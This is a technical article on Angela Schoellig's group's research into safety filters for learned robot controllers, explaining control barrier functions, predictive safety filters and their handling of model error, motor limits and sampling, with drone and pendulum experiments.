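# Angela Schoellig's work on safety filters for learned robot controllers

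## What a safety filter does and what its certificate means

Angela Schoellig is a German roboticist who develops learning methods for robots that must respect safety limits. One of her group's main subjects is the safety filter, a layer between a controller and a robot that passes safe commands and replaces each unsafe one with the nearest safe command it can find. Schoellig completed her doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2013 and then taught at the University of Toronto. According to the Humboldt Foundation, she took up a Humboldt Professorship at the Technical University of Munich in April 2022. Her Learning Systems and Robotics Lab works at both universities. The people who developed the filters with her include Lukas Brunke, Siqi Zhou, Federico Pizarro Bejarano and Ralf Römer, and the group has tried the filters on small drones and a robot arm.

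A learned controller, or policy, is often a neural network that turns the robot's current situation into a command. Training adjusts the network until it does well in the situations it meets, but does not prove that a drone, for example, will stay inside its flight area or below its speed limit in other situations. Schoellig's group calls a policy without such a proof uncertified. The filter makes up for the missing proof, so it has to work whatever command the network outputs.

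Schoellig thinks robots need both learning and guarantees. In the Technical University of Munich's *Robotics and AI as the decathlon of engineering sciences* (2023), she gave the example of a robot that must find a certain room in a building. The robot has to learn because no programmer knows every detail of the route beforehand. At a press briefing transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *Stand der Robotikforschung in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), a journalist asked how anyone could be sure that a robot in a hospital or care home does what it should. Schoellig replied that there is currently nothing better than data-based AI for making sense of an unfamiliar room, but that it is hard to show that such methods always work. She said guarantees of safety or performance are therefore needed, and described them as an open research field in which some approaches already succeed.

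### Three approaches, three levels of safety

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a survey with Schoellig as last author, sets out the group's framework. It describes a control problem by a model of how the robot moves, a cost function that measures how well it does its task, and constraints it must respect. Engineers know part of each beforehand and must learn the rest from data. The survey sorts existing research into three approaches and tests an example of each in simulation.

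One approach is to learn the uncertain part of the robot's motion and plan cautiously with the improved model. In the example, a quadrotor's controller started with a model that overstated the vehicle's mass and moment of inertia by 50%. Under a standard predictive controller that planned with this model, the quadrotor quickly crossed a position limit. A second controller learned a correction from 800 samples, or 80 seconds of data, and kept the quadrotor at a distance from the limit that grew with the statistical uncertainty of its predictions.

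Another approach encourages safety within reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error to earn more reward. It was tested on the cart-pole task, in which a cart balances a pole, with a limit on the cart's position. Penalizing the policy for coming close to the limit substantially reduced violations during training, and a learned safety layer reduced them further, with no loss of final performance. All versions took more than nine hours of simulated time to train.

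Safety filters belong to the third approach, which certifies a policy's commands without changing the policy. Brunke and colleagues again used the cart-pole, this time adding a planning-based filter to a mediocre policy. The policy violated the constraints on its own, but the filter kept the cart-pole within them, intervening mostly near their boundary. They call this a proof of concept and did not intend the three trials as a competition.

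The survey also grades methods by the strength of their safety guarantees. A constraint can be written as a function c of the state and the command that is zero or negative whenever the robot meets the constraint.

- At Level I the method only encourages c ≤ 0. It may tolerate an overshoot at a price, for instance, or cap the expected total over a whole run.
- At Level II the constraint holds with at least a chosen probability: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p, with p below 1.
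- At Level III c ≤ 0 holds at every step.

One robot can combine levels, typically with hard limits on the motors and softer ones on position. Much of the reinforcement-learning work in the survey is at Level I. The certification methods reach Level II or III, but they require a model of the robot in advance and a bound on how wrong that model can be.

### Permitted states and safe states

A few definitions are needed before the filter itself. The state x is the set of numbers that suffices to predict how the robot will move; for a drone it includes position, velocity and tilt. The command u is what the controller can set at each moment, such as thrust. The nominal model is the approximate equation of motion that connects the two, and for most of the filters in this field it has the form

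dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u,

in which the command enters linearly.

A state that the constraints permit can still be unsafe, because a violation may already be unavoidable. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) includes a braking problem in which a vehicle can brake at 5 m/s² at most, so it needs 3.6 metres to stop from 6 m/s. If it is moving at that speed 3 metres from the obstacle, it still satisfies every constraint, but no command can prevent a collision.

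A safe set is a set of states that meet the constraints and from which some allowed command always keeps the robot inside the set. It excludes states that meet the constraints now but from which the robot cannot avoid violating them later. Control theorists call the property of being able to stay in the set invariance (strictly, control invariance, since it depends on choosing the right command). Because of this property, a computer only has to check that the robot will stay in the set for the next moment to know that it can keep meeting the constraints at all later times, since every state in the set has an allowed command that keeps the robot there.

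Finding some safe set is usually easy. Hsu and colleagues point out that the collision-free states at rest form one. A robot confined to that set would never move, so a useful set has to be large. The standard numerical method for finding the largest one requires exponentially more computation as the number of state variables grows. Most practical filters therefore use a smaller set, so they sometimes forbid manoeuvres that would have been safe.

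### The barrier condition

The simplest filter applies the policy's commands unchanged until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set, then switches to a backup controller. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues simulated this filter on an inverted pendulum with a weak motor. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but the command switched rapidly between policy and backup at the edge, an effect known as chattering. The safe set also covered only a small part of the permitted states.

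A control barrier function, or CBF, brings the correction in gradually. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero at its boundary, so h works as a measure of the remaining margin. To count as a CBF, h must be such that at every state in the safe set at least one allowed command satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γ(h(x)).

Here γ is a class-K function, meaning an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. Far inside the set, γ(h) is large and the margin may shrink fast. The permitted rate of decrease falls towards zero near the boundary. On the boundary, the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ 0, so the margin cannot shrink further. Nagumo proved this boundary case in 1942. Brunke and colleagues state the condition in its simplest form, with γ(h) = h.

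The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every control step. If π(x) is the policy's command, the filter chooses the allowed u that will

minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γ(h(x)).

By the chain rule, dh/dt equals ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u), which is linear in u. Minimizing a quadratic cost under linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers can solve small ones while the robot moves. The solution, called the certified input, is the command the robot receives. If the policy's command already satisfies the condition, the minimum is at u = π(x) and the filter leaves the command unchanged.

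Take a robot on a line that obeys dx/dt = u, so that the command is simply its velocity, with a wall at x = 1. Let h = 1 − x, the distance to the wall, and γ(h) = h. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition −u ≥ −(1 − x) rearranges to

u ≤ 1 − x.

The robot's speed toward the wall may not exceed its remaining distance from the wall. At x = 0.8, the limit is 0.2. If the policy's command is 0.5, the filter sends 0.2, the nearest command that meets the condition. It would not change a command of 0.1 or any command to back away.

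If the policy keeps commanding 0.5, the robot without the filter hits the wall after 0.4 seconds (taking metres and seconds as units). With the filter, the distance obeys dh/dt = −h, so h(t) = 0.2e⁻ᵗ. The robot is about 7 centimetres from the wall after one second and 1 centimetre after three, but it never reaches the wall. The choice of γ sets how cautious the filter is. With γ(h) = 5h, the limit at x = 0.8 would be 1.0, so the command of 0.5 would pass, and the filter would first intervene at x = 0.9. Both versions are equally safe in theory, but on a real robot the second leaves less room for a wrong model or a late correction. The group's own work on barrier functions starts from this problem.

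The same is true of the braking vehicle, a system with momentum. Hess and colleagues use h = −x − v²/(2a), with the obstacle at x = 0 and a the maximum braking rate, so h is the distance left after an emergency stop. Their simulated policy never brakes. At 6 m/s, the switching filter brakes at full force once the vehicle is 3.6 metres from the obstacle. With γ(h) = 2h, the CBF condition starts to bind at 6.6 metres, and the vehicle slows more gently.

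The quadratic program finds the nearest safe command for the present instant only. Ideally, a filter would minimize the total change to the policy's commands over the whole run, but Wabersich and colleagues explain that this is rarely feasible, not least because nobody knows in advance what the policy will command. The filter also doesn't help the policy complete its task. It repeatedly holds back a policy that keeps pushing at a constraint, as at the wall, and Brunke and colleagues warn that designing the policy and the filter separately can lead to poor performance.

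The program does not supply h either. Writing down h is easy for the wall, but there is no general method for robots with more complicated dynamics or tight motor limits. According to Hess and colleagues, hand-designed functions tend to be conservative.

Schoellig's group builds on tools that others invented. The usual reference for filters built from CBFs and quadratic programs is a 2017 paper by Aaron Ames, Xiangru Xu, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger introduced predictive filters, which accept a command only if they can plan a safe continuation, in papers from 2018 and 2021. Schoellig's group has largely contributed by studying what happens when the textbook assumptions fail. One 2024 paper on the Dynamic Systems Lab's *Safe Robot Learning* page derives conditions under which a barrier filter still works with limited motors and an uncertain model, and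 another from that year deals with filters that compute commands only at intervals. Later work extends the filters to rules that depend on the kinds of objects around a robot. The group also built safe-control-gym, the open-source simulation suite used in the survey's trials, so that others could compare methods on equal terms.

### Certificate and certification

The certificate is a theorem about the CBF condition. It guarantees that h never becomes negative if the robot starts in the safe set, the model is right, the state is measured correctly, h is a valid CBF for the commands that the motors can deliver, and the filter enforces the condition at every instant. Hsu and colleagues answer the common complaint that research on guarantees aims for "absolute safety". They regard that as a misreading, since a guarantee only specifies the conditions under which a particular kind of failure will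 not happen.

The robot at the wall shows why the conditions matter. If the real wall is moved to 0.95 and the filter's h is left unchanged, the filter still calculates correctly at every step, but the robot touches the wall after about 1.4 seconds. Brunke and colleagues list checking assumptions among the field's open challenges because some, such as a bound on disturbances, are difficult to verify before the robot has operated.

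Certification in the regulatory sense is a different undertaking, and the shared vocabulary invites confusion. Hess and colleagues, control engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared safety filters with the industrial standards on functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly. IEC 61508 is the most general of these standards. They require a developer to identify hazards, to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and to demonstrate the reduction with documented evidence. Risk here combines how severe a harm is with how probable it is, and one way to calculate it multiplies four quantities:

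- how often hazardous behaviour occurs
- the probability that it leads to a critical event
- the probability that nothing can then bring the event under control
- the probability that severe harm follows

A filter acts on the third probability in the product. A robot that never leaves its safe set always has a safe command available, so in the ideal case that probability is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation, since it assumes complete knowledge of the disturbances and accurate measurement of the state. On a real machine, the filter can only reduce that probability.

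They still view filters favourably overall, and the standards give filters some support. IEC 61508 recommends formal methods, especially for more demanding applications. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, recommends that something monitor a learned component and intervene when needed, which is essentially what a filter does. A proof that covers a whole class of situations could also reduce the testing needed, which in automated driving is estimated at up to hundreds of millions of miles. They say it is an open question whether it would do so in practice.

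Much of the work remains outside the filter. Someone has to define the conditions in which the robot may operate and identify the hazards, and the filter can enforce only the safe set that results. Someone must also prove that this set is invariant. Hess and colleagues caution that for a complicated robot with an uncertain model, this can take as much effort as validating the original controller would have.

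## How barrier-function filters cope with model error, input limits and sampling

An error in the model of the robot's motion can cause the same kind of failure as an error in the wall's position. Suppose the robot obeys dx/dt = u + 0.1, perhaps because the floor slopes, but the filter uses dx/dt = u. The policy keeps pushing toward the wall, so the filter sends the largest command it permits, u = 1 − x, and the robot moves at 1.1 − x. Starting from x = 0.8, it reaches the wall at x = 1 after about 1.1 seconds. If the wall were only a line on the floor, the robot would cross it and settle at x = 1.1.

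An engineer who knows that the error is at most 0.1 can add a margin and require u ≤ 0.9 − x. With the full error, the robot moves at 1 − x and never reaches the wall. But it stops at 0.9 when there is no error, and at 0.8 when the full error acts in the opposite direction. The margin therefore keeps the robot out of space it could safely use whenever the real error is smaller than the assumed one.

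### Learning the error while the robot runs

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression*, tried to recover some of that space by learning the model error during operation. Earlier learned filters typically needed enough training data in advance, and their guarantees didn't cover the learning period.

The method treats the true motion as the nominal model plus an unknown error d(x,u). The filter only needs the effect of this error on h, which is a single number:

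δ(x,u) = ∇h(x)·d(x,u).

The true dh/dt is the nominal prediction plus δ. The engineer must supply a bound ρ on the model error, with |δ| ≤ ρ for all permitted states and commands. In the wall example, ρ is 0.1. Before it has learned anything, the filter uses a smaller safe set, h − ρ ≥ 0, which produces the margin above. The margin is sufficient only if γ is steep enough; the paper's condition is ρ ≤ −γ(−ρ). For γ(h) = h the two sides are equal. With γ(h) = h/2 the robot would end up at 1.1 again, despite the margin.

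Next, the filter estimates δ from recent measurements. It compares the observed change in h with the nominal prediction and fits the difference by Bayesian linear regression, which finds weights for a fixed list of functions and calculates how uncertain the fit is. The proof of safety depends on every function in the list being zero when h = 0. The paper's test used h, h² and so on up to h⁵, each alone and multiplied by the command. The learned correction is therefore zero at the boundary of the safe set, whatever the weights. There the filter uses only the worst-case bound, which requires the nominal model to predict dh/dt ≥ ρ so that the true value is at least zero. Bad data can distort the correction inside the set, but cannot make the filter pass a command that takes the robot across the boundary.

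Inside the set, the learned terms relax the condition by an amount that grows with h, so the filter can certify more commands. If they add 4h in the wall example, the limit u ≤ 0.9 − x becomes u ≤ 5(1 − x) − 0.1, and a robot without model error stops at 0.98 instead of 0.9. Both limits are −0.1 at x = 1, so the protection at the wall is unchanged.

The filter averages two commands, one from the cautious condition and one from the learned condition, and gives the learned one less weight when the regression is uncertain. Because dh/dt is linear in u, the average of two commands that are safe at the boundary is also safe there. If the uncertainty grows too large, the robot returns to the smaller set until the estimate improves.

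Brunke and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 1 kg, which the nominal model put at 0.96 kg. They used

h = 1 − (θ/π)² − (θ̇/5)²,

where θ is the angle from the hanging position and θ̇ is its rate of change. This h lets the pendulum rise to the upright position but not swing past it. They set ρ to 0.5, a deliberately cautious value that halves the area of the safe set and keeps the pendulum at least 53° short of upright. The policy alone left the safe set. The learned filter, which used only the latest 0.2 seconds of data, held the pendulum at the boundary of the full set, much as a filter with the true model did.

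The example is easy, with a 4% error in one parameter and perfect state measurements. The guarantee also depends entirely on ρ. If the engineer sets ρ too low, the learning cannot repair the condition at the boundary, because the correction is designed to be zero there.

### Commands that the motors cannot give

A filter with an accurate model can still fail if its condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. The function h for the braking vehicle was derived for a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s². If worn brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², the highest achievable dh/dt at the boundary is −0.2v, or −1.2 m/s at a speed of 6 m/s. The condition requires dh/dt to be at least zero there, so the quadratic program has no solution and the vehicle leaves the safe set.

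In *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write that methods for learning the CBF condition from data had mostly left out input limits. They first check that at every state on the safe set's boundary, where h = 0, some allowed command gives dh/dt ≥ 0. The choice of γ doesn't affect this test, since γ(0) is always zero. If any state fails, the engineer needs a different safe set.

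Inside the set, the choice of γ does matter. For each value c of the margin, Brunke and colleagues look for the state in which the motors are least able to stop h from falling, and define

γ_min(c) = −min over {x : h(x) = c} of max over allowed u of dh/dt.

The motors can meet the CBF condition for any class-K function that lies on or above γ_min. An optimisation picks the function in this set that is closest to the fastest fall in h that the motors could cause at each margin, with the aim of overruling as few harmless commands as possible. The optimisation runs on sampled states before the robot starts, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables and commands.

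Other researchers had proposed adjusting γ while the robot moves, so that the quadratic program always has a solution. Brunke and colleagues compared this adaptive method with their own filter on a simulated pendulum with a torque limit of 15 N·m, using a function h that was valid only for unlimited torque. With their advance check, they found that the slightly smaller set h ≥ 0.005 could be kept safe. When the pendulum started inside this smaller set, their filter kept it there, while the adaptive method, from the same starting points, sometimes let it leave even the original set.

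For an uncertain robot, they replace the unknown dh/dt with a learned estimate. Several neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights, each predict dh/dt. Their average is μ and the spread of their predictions is σ. The filter then requires

μ(x,u) − sσ(x,u) ≥ −γ(h(x)),

where s sets the degree of caution. The spread depends on the command, so the program is no longer quadratic, but it belongs to another class (second-order cone programs) that computers also solve quickly. If no command satisfies the condition at some boundary state, the engineer must collect more data or accept a smaller set.

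The guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that μ and σ describe the real error reliably. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, then limits the chance of a wrong prediction to 1/s². The group used s = 3, so the CBF condition can be met with a probability of at least 8/9 at any instant. This is a weak guarantee for a flight, because if errors at successive steps were independent, the bound for ten steps in a row would be 31%. Brunke and colleagues leave guarantees over a period of time to future work.

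The flight test used a Crazyflie 2.1, a quadrotor that weighs about 30 grams. A separate controller kept it level, so it moved only up and down, and the thrust could differ from hovering thrust by at most 8.6% of the drone's weight. The policy made it sink from a height of 1.4 metres. Without a filter, the drone hit the floor. It still left the safe set with a filter that used only the simple nominal model, but stayed inside when the filter used five networks to correct that model.

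These flights are better evidence for the learned correction than for the treatment of motor limits. Brunke and colleagues note that the drone had enough thrust to increase h at every margin in the test, so the lower limit on γ never took effect.

### When the command has no influence on h

The CBF certificate assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer holds each command until the next calculation. For many common choices of h, holding the command is worse than a short delay, because in some states the condition places no limit on the command. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem on a falling Crazyflie in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*.

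The drone again moved only vertically. Let z be its height, v its vertical speed, m its mass and u the thrust beyond what it needs to hover, so that dz/dt = v and dv/dt = u/m. The safe set was an ellipse in height and speed:

h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v².

It allows heights between about 0.25 and 2 metres and speeds up to 0.5 m/s. Differentiating gives

dh/dt = −2.62(z − 1.125)v − 8vu/m.

Both terms of dh/dt contain the vertical speed v, so when v is zero, dh/dt is zero for every thrust. The CBF condition then becomes 0 ≥ −γ(h), which is true everywhere in the safe set. The filter therefore passes any command from the policy, even a command to descend when the drone is already at the lowest permitted height.

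In continuous time, v would become negative a moment later and the filter would respond. On the real drone, the computer held each command for 0.167 seconds. The policy reduced the thrust by 5% of the drone's weight mg. If the drone starts at rest at the bottom of the ellipse, one interval of that command gives it a downward speed of 8 cm/s and lowers h to about −0.04, outside the safe set.

The correction that follows can be large and abrupt. With γ(h) = h, a drone sinking at speed s at the bottom of the ellipse must satisfy u/m ≥ 0.29 − h/(8s). When s is very small, almost any thrust meets this requirement inside the set, but the required thrust becomes very large once h is negative. If that thrust sends the drone upwards, the same division by a small speed produces a large command downwards.

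In the experiment, the standard filter chattered between −0.14mg and 0.37mg near zero vertical speed, and the drone left the safe set. Faster sampling alone does not solve the problem. In a simulation with a one-millisecond time step, the filter still chattered and the drone still left the set.

Control theorists describe the fault in terms of relative degree, the number of times one must differentiate h with respect to time before the command appears. The relative degree is one where v is nonzero and higher at v = 0, but the usual theory assumes it is the same everywhere. Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies on the drone.

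- A penalty pulls the filter's command towards a known safe backup policy, more strongly as the command's influence on h fades. The backup here was to hover. The drone stayed in the safe set, and the remaining chattering ranged only from −0.0016mg to 0.02mg. This adds almost no computation, but someone has to provide a safe backup that also brings the robot out of the problem states. Otherwise the filter goes on using the backup forever.
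- Rotating the ellipse by 30° moves the problem states to a region where the policy does no harm. The drone passed through that region without chattering and ended up hovering inside the new set. The engineer has to know how the policy behaves there and must check that the rotated h is still a valid CBF. A rotated ellipse also has the same area as the original, so part of it lies outside the original limits.
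- Five straight-line constraints can replace the ellipse, each chosen so that thrust always affects it. The chattering disappeared. The drone briefly crossed the new, smaller boundary but stayed inside the original ellipse. Brunke and colleagues suggest model error or the long sampling interval as the cause. This remedy gives up a large part of the safe set and works only for convex shapes, those without dents.

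The penalty is the most practical of the three for complicated robots, since finding all the states where the command loses its influence can take too much computation. But it sacrifices the most performance if the backup is conservative. None of the three came with a proof that covers the drone's sampling interval.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024) later showed, in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, that the problem is unavoidable for a large class of filters. If the safe set is bounded and described by a single smooth h, and the command acts in a fixed direction, then the command has no first-order effect on h in at least one boundary state. This is because the outward direction takes every possible orientation along a closed boundary, so somewhere it must be perpendicular to the direction in which the command acts.

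They therefore use several CBFs, chosen so that the command affects at least one of them in every state. In a further drone test they used two CBFs, each defining a large ellipsoid. Thrust does not affect the first at an upward speed of 2.5 m/s, or the second at a downward speed of 2.5 m/s. The safe set is the overlap of the two ellipsoids, which only allows vertical speeds up to about 0.7 m/s, so the drone cannot reach either of those speeds while inside it. The drone stayed in the safe set with this pair, but oscillated and left it when the filter used a single CBF.

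The paper also derives the longest sampling interval for which the guarantee holds. In a simulation of a simple two-variable system, the two-CBF filter met this requirement at 10,000 calculations per second, with a tiny safety margin. At 100 per second, the program had no solution with the necessary margin, so the guarantee no longer applied, although the simulated system behaved much the same without the margin. The drone's filter worked at 60 per second, which suggests that the bound is very cautious, but Brunke and colleagues give no guarantee for that flight.

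Work outside the group approaches sampling differently. *Enhanced safe control for arbitrary relative degree* (2026) formulates the barrier condition in discrete time and allows the relative degree to vary. If the sampling period is short enough, the method guarantees that the robot stays within a bounded distance of the safe set, but not that it stays inside the set.

*Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) objects to simplified drone models in general. When a filter certifies an acceleration and leaves an ordinary low-level controller to produce it, the certificate covers only the simplified model, not the whole drone. The paper instead differentiates the position constraint four times, until the thrust and the three body torques appear. The objection also applies to the Crazyflie flights, because their calculations treated the drone's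 attitude controller as reliable or modeled it very simply.

### Designing barrier functions from their gradients

Straight lines and ellipsoids fit many safe sets badly. In *Addressing Relative Degree Issues in Control Barrier Function Synthesis*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose a way to follow the original boundary more closely, including some boundaries with dents. They start with the gradient of h, which gives the direction and rate of its steepest increase, because the gradient determines whether the command can influence h.

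For example, suppose a robot moves between walls at x = 0 and x = 1. The single function h = x(1 − x) is zero at both walls, but its slope is zero halfway between them, so the filter places no limit on the command there. Using one function for each wall, h₁ = x and h₂ = 1 − x, avoids this problem. Both have a constant, nonzero slope, so the command always affects them.

For a more complicated set, the method divides the boundary into pieces and assigns one function to each. An optimisation chooses gradients close to those that would preserve the shape of the boundary, under two conditions. First, every command must influence every function, because otherwise the filter could limit a drone's thrust but leave its tilt unchecked. Second, at least one command must satisfy all the barrier conditions at once. Where the original boundary violates the first condition, the method cuts off a small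 part of the set.

The last step is to find a function h that has the chosen gradient and is zero on its piece of the boundary. This is a boundary value problem, and exact solutions are rarely available. The group uses physics-informed neural networks, whose training penalizes errors in the network's derivatives as well as in its values. The training reduces the sum of the average squared error in the gradient at sampled states and the average squared error in h at sampled boundary points.

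The group first tested the method on a simulated drone moving vertically, with a safe set that had dents. Ten networks represented the set's boundary. Under a constant upward command, a filter with one conventional CBF let the drone leave the set, while the ten-network filter kept it inside without chattering. On a real drone, eight networks approximated an ellipse and the filter ran 70 times per second. The single-CBF filter produced large swings in the command near the boundary, while the network filter kept the drone in the safe set without chattering.

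The method does not certify the networks' approximation error. The safety theorem applies only if the barrier conditions hold in every state, which low average error at sampled points does not establish. Between the samples, a network's gradient could be wrong enough to remove the command's influence or to leave no command that satisfies all the conditions. Brunke and colleagues describe a network design that makes h exactly zero on the boundary when a suitable formula for the boundary exists, but the gradient is still approximate. The method also assumes that commands are unlimited, so an engineer would have to check the finished networks against the robot's motor limits.

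## Predictive safety filters and training with a filter in place

Before the robot starts, a barrier-function filter needs a function h that is valid over the whole safe set. A predictive safety filter instead checks safety while the robot moves, by planning ahead from the current state. It accepts a command if it can find a continuation that respects every constraint and ends in a small region already known to be safe. The plan includes the motor limits, so the filter never relies on a command that the nominal motors cannot deliver.

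### One cycle of the filter

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, describe the filter for a robot that receives a new command at fixed time steps. The nominal model f̄ predicts the next state, and the real state differs from the prediction by an error w:

x_{k+1} = f̄(x_k, u_k) + w_k, with w_k in W.

The set W is the model error bound. In the group's experiments, it contains every error up to size w_max. The engineer also supplies a terminal set, a safe set in which a known controller can keep the robot under any error in W. For the braking vehicle, the terminal set could be all states in which the vehicle is stopped in front of the obstacle.

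One cycle has four steps:

1. The filter receives the state x_k and the policy's command π(x_k).
2. For a candidate sequence of H commands, it calculates the set X_i of all states that the robot could reach after i steps, given any errors in W.
3. It searches for a sequence that keeps every X_i within the constraints and puts X_H inside the terminal set. If there are several, it takes one whose first command is closest to π(x_k).
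4. It sends that first command to the robot, discards the rest and starts again with the next measurement.

As an optimisation problem, the filter must

minimise ‖π(x_k) − u₀‖² over u₀, …, u_{H−1}

subject to

- x_k ∈ X₀
- X_{i+1} ⊇ {f̄(x, u_i) + w : x ∈ X_i, w ∈ W}
- X_i ⊆ permitted states, and u_i ∈ allowed commands
- X_H ⊆ terminal set.

Exact sets of reachable states take too long to compute, so practical predictive safety filters plan a single nominal path, enclose the possible errors in a tube around it, and tighten the constraints by the tube's width. A feedback controller holds the real robot near the path so that the tube does not keep growing.

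Suppose the braking vehicle has a perfect model and gets a new command every 0.1 seconds. It is moving at 6 m/s, 4.5 metres from the obstacle, and the policy never brakes. If it coasts for one step, it will be 3.9 metres away, more than the 3.6 metres it needs to stop, so the filter passes the command. Another step of coasting would leave only 3.3 metres. The filter therefore brakes at 2.5 m/s², the least that still allows a stop in time, and at the next step it has to brake at the full 5 m/s². A full stop from 6 m/s takes 12 steps, so a filter with a horizon H shorter than that would find no plan at that speed, even on an empty road.

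### Why a plan now means a plan later

The guarantee rests on recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Suppose the filter found the plan u₀, u₁, …, u_{H−1} at step k and the robot carried out u₀. Because the real error was in W, the robot is now in X₁. The filter has already checked that the remaining commands work from every state in X₁, and they lead to the terminal set in H − 1 steps. The new plan needs one more command, which the terminal controller can supply because it keeps the robot in the terminal set for another step. The remaining commands followed by this one form a valid plan at step k + 1, so the optimisation has at least one solution, though it may find a better one. The same reasoning applies at every step after that.

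The proof holds whatever the policy outputs, but it requires the real error to stay within the bound set by W. If the error is larger, the robot can end up outside X₁, where the old plan has no guarantee. The next optimisation may then have no solution, and the theorem does not specify what the robot should do in that case.

This design requires less work from the engineer than a barrier filter does, but more computation on the robot. The engineer needs a terminal set and an error bound, but no function h for the whole safe set, which makes the approach attractive for robots with many state variables and for constraints that change during operation. However, the computer must plan H commands at every step, while a barrier filter solves a small quadratic program for one command. The filter also checks the constraints only at the time steps, so the engineer has to allow for motion between them.

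### Correcting more than the next command

Barrier filters can chatter where the command loses its influence on the barrier function h. Predictive filters have a different problem because their objective penalizes only the first correction in the plan. Later corrections can be large without penalty, so the filter lets the robot come very close to a limit before it intervenes. This late correction is often strong enough to push the robot away from the limit, where the policy's command is safe again. The filter then passes the command, and the robot returns to the limit.

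Chattering can also undermine the guarantee. Engineers usually estimate the error bound W from recorded motion, and if the recordings contain no such rapid switching, the real error during chattering may exceed W.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the objective to count the first M corrections:

minimise Σ w(j)‖π(x_j) − u_j‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1.

Here w(j) is a weight, not a model error. They set it to 0.85ʲ, so later corrections count for less. The constraints and the proof of recursive feasibility stay the same. In the braking example, the original filter first intervenes less than 4.2 metres from the obstacle. With M = 10 and a horizon of at least 22 steps, the modified filter would start to slow the vehicle at 9.6 metres, gently at first.

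The new objective requires a forecast of the policy's commands, which the filter gets by running the policy on the nominal model for M steps without corrections. This works for a neural network that the filter can query, but not for a human operator. A poor forecast can make the motion less smooth, but it doesn't affect safety because the forecast appears only in the objective.

The group compared this filter with an approach that Tearle and colleagues had used in a 2021 predictive filter for miniature racing cars, the only earlier predictive filter on a real robot that the group knew of. That approach penalizes every change in the command, which also smooths the motion but alters rapid commands even when they are safe.

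In the simulated cart-pole task, the filters corrected a classical controller and two learned policies. The cart had to follow a moving target while the pole stayed within 9.2° of upright. The multi-step filter cut the rate of change of the commands by up to 73% and the largest correction by up to 52% compared with the one-step filter. Solving the problem took about 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10. The group chose starting states from which the one-step filter already kept the constraints, so the results compare smoothness, not how many violations each filter prevents.

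For the real flights, a Crazyflie had to follow a target that swung 1.5 metres to either side, although the drone's position limit was 0.75 metres. The target's top speed, about 0.94 m/s, was also nearly twice the drone's speed limit. The controller was a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical design that multiplies the state error by fixed gains. These flights therefore tested the filter on a real drone, but not with a learned policy. Each filter flew five times, with these average results:

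| | No filter | One-step | One-step with smoothing penalty | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of commands (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 23.21 | 13.69 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Corrected steps, out of 497 | – | 76 | 299 | 81 | 175 | 194 |

Near the position limits, the drone's oscillation averaged 16.3 cm with the one-step filter and 3.6 cm with M = 10. The M = 10 filter intervened more than twice as often because it acts earlier. Neither filter let the drone come very close to the limits, partly because the error bound w_max was large (0.0449, compared with 0.0014 for the cart-pole). The group had estimated w_max as the largest prediction error in its test recordings, so the error in a later flight could exceed it.

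### Training with the filter in the loop

The multi-step filter accounts for the policy's behaviour, and a policy trained with a filter in place can also learn to account for the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested three changes to reinforcement learning.

- **Filtered actions.** The filter corrects every command during training. The learning algorithm in the study, PPO, still records the command that the policy proposed, so from the policy's point of view the filter is part of the environment.
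- **Penalized corrections.** The policy loses α‖u_proposed − u_certified‖² in reward at each step, which gives it a reason to avoid commands that the filter would have to change.
- **Safe resets.** Each practice run starts from a random state for which the filter can find a plan. If it finds none, the program draws another state.

In the main simulation, a drone had to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than its position limits allowed. It earned up to 1 point per step for staying near the target, for a maximum of 250. The group trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states. The ordinary policies trained without a filter, some with a fixed penalty for each violation. But all returns in the first column below come from tests with a filter.

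| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands | Training steps with violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| All three changes, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

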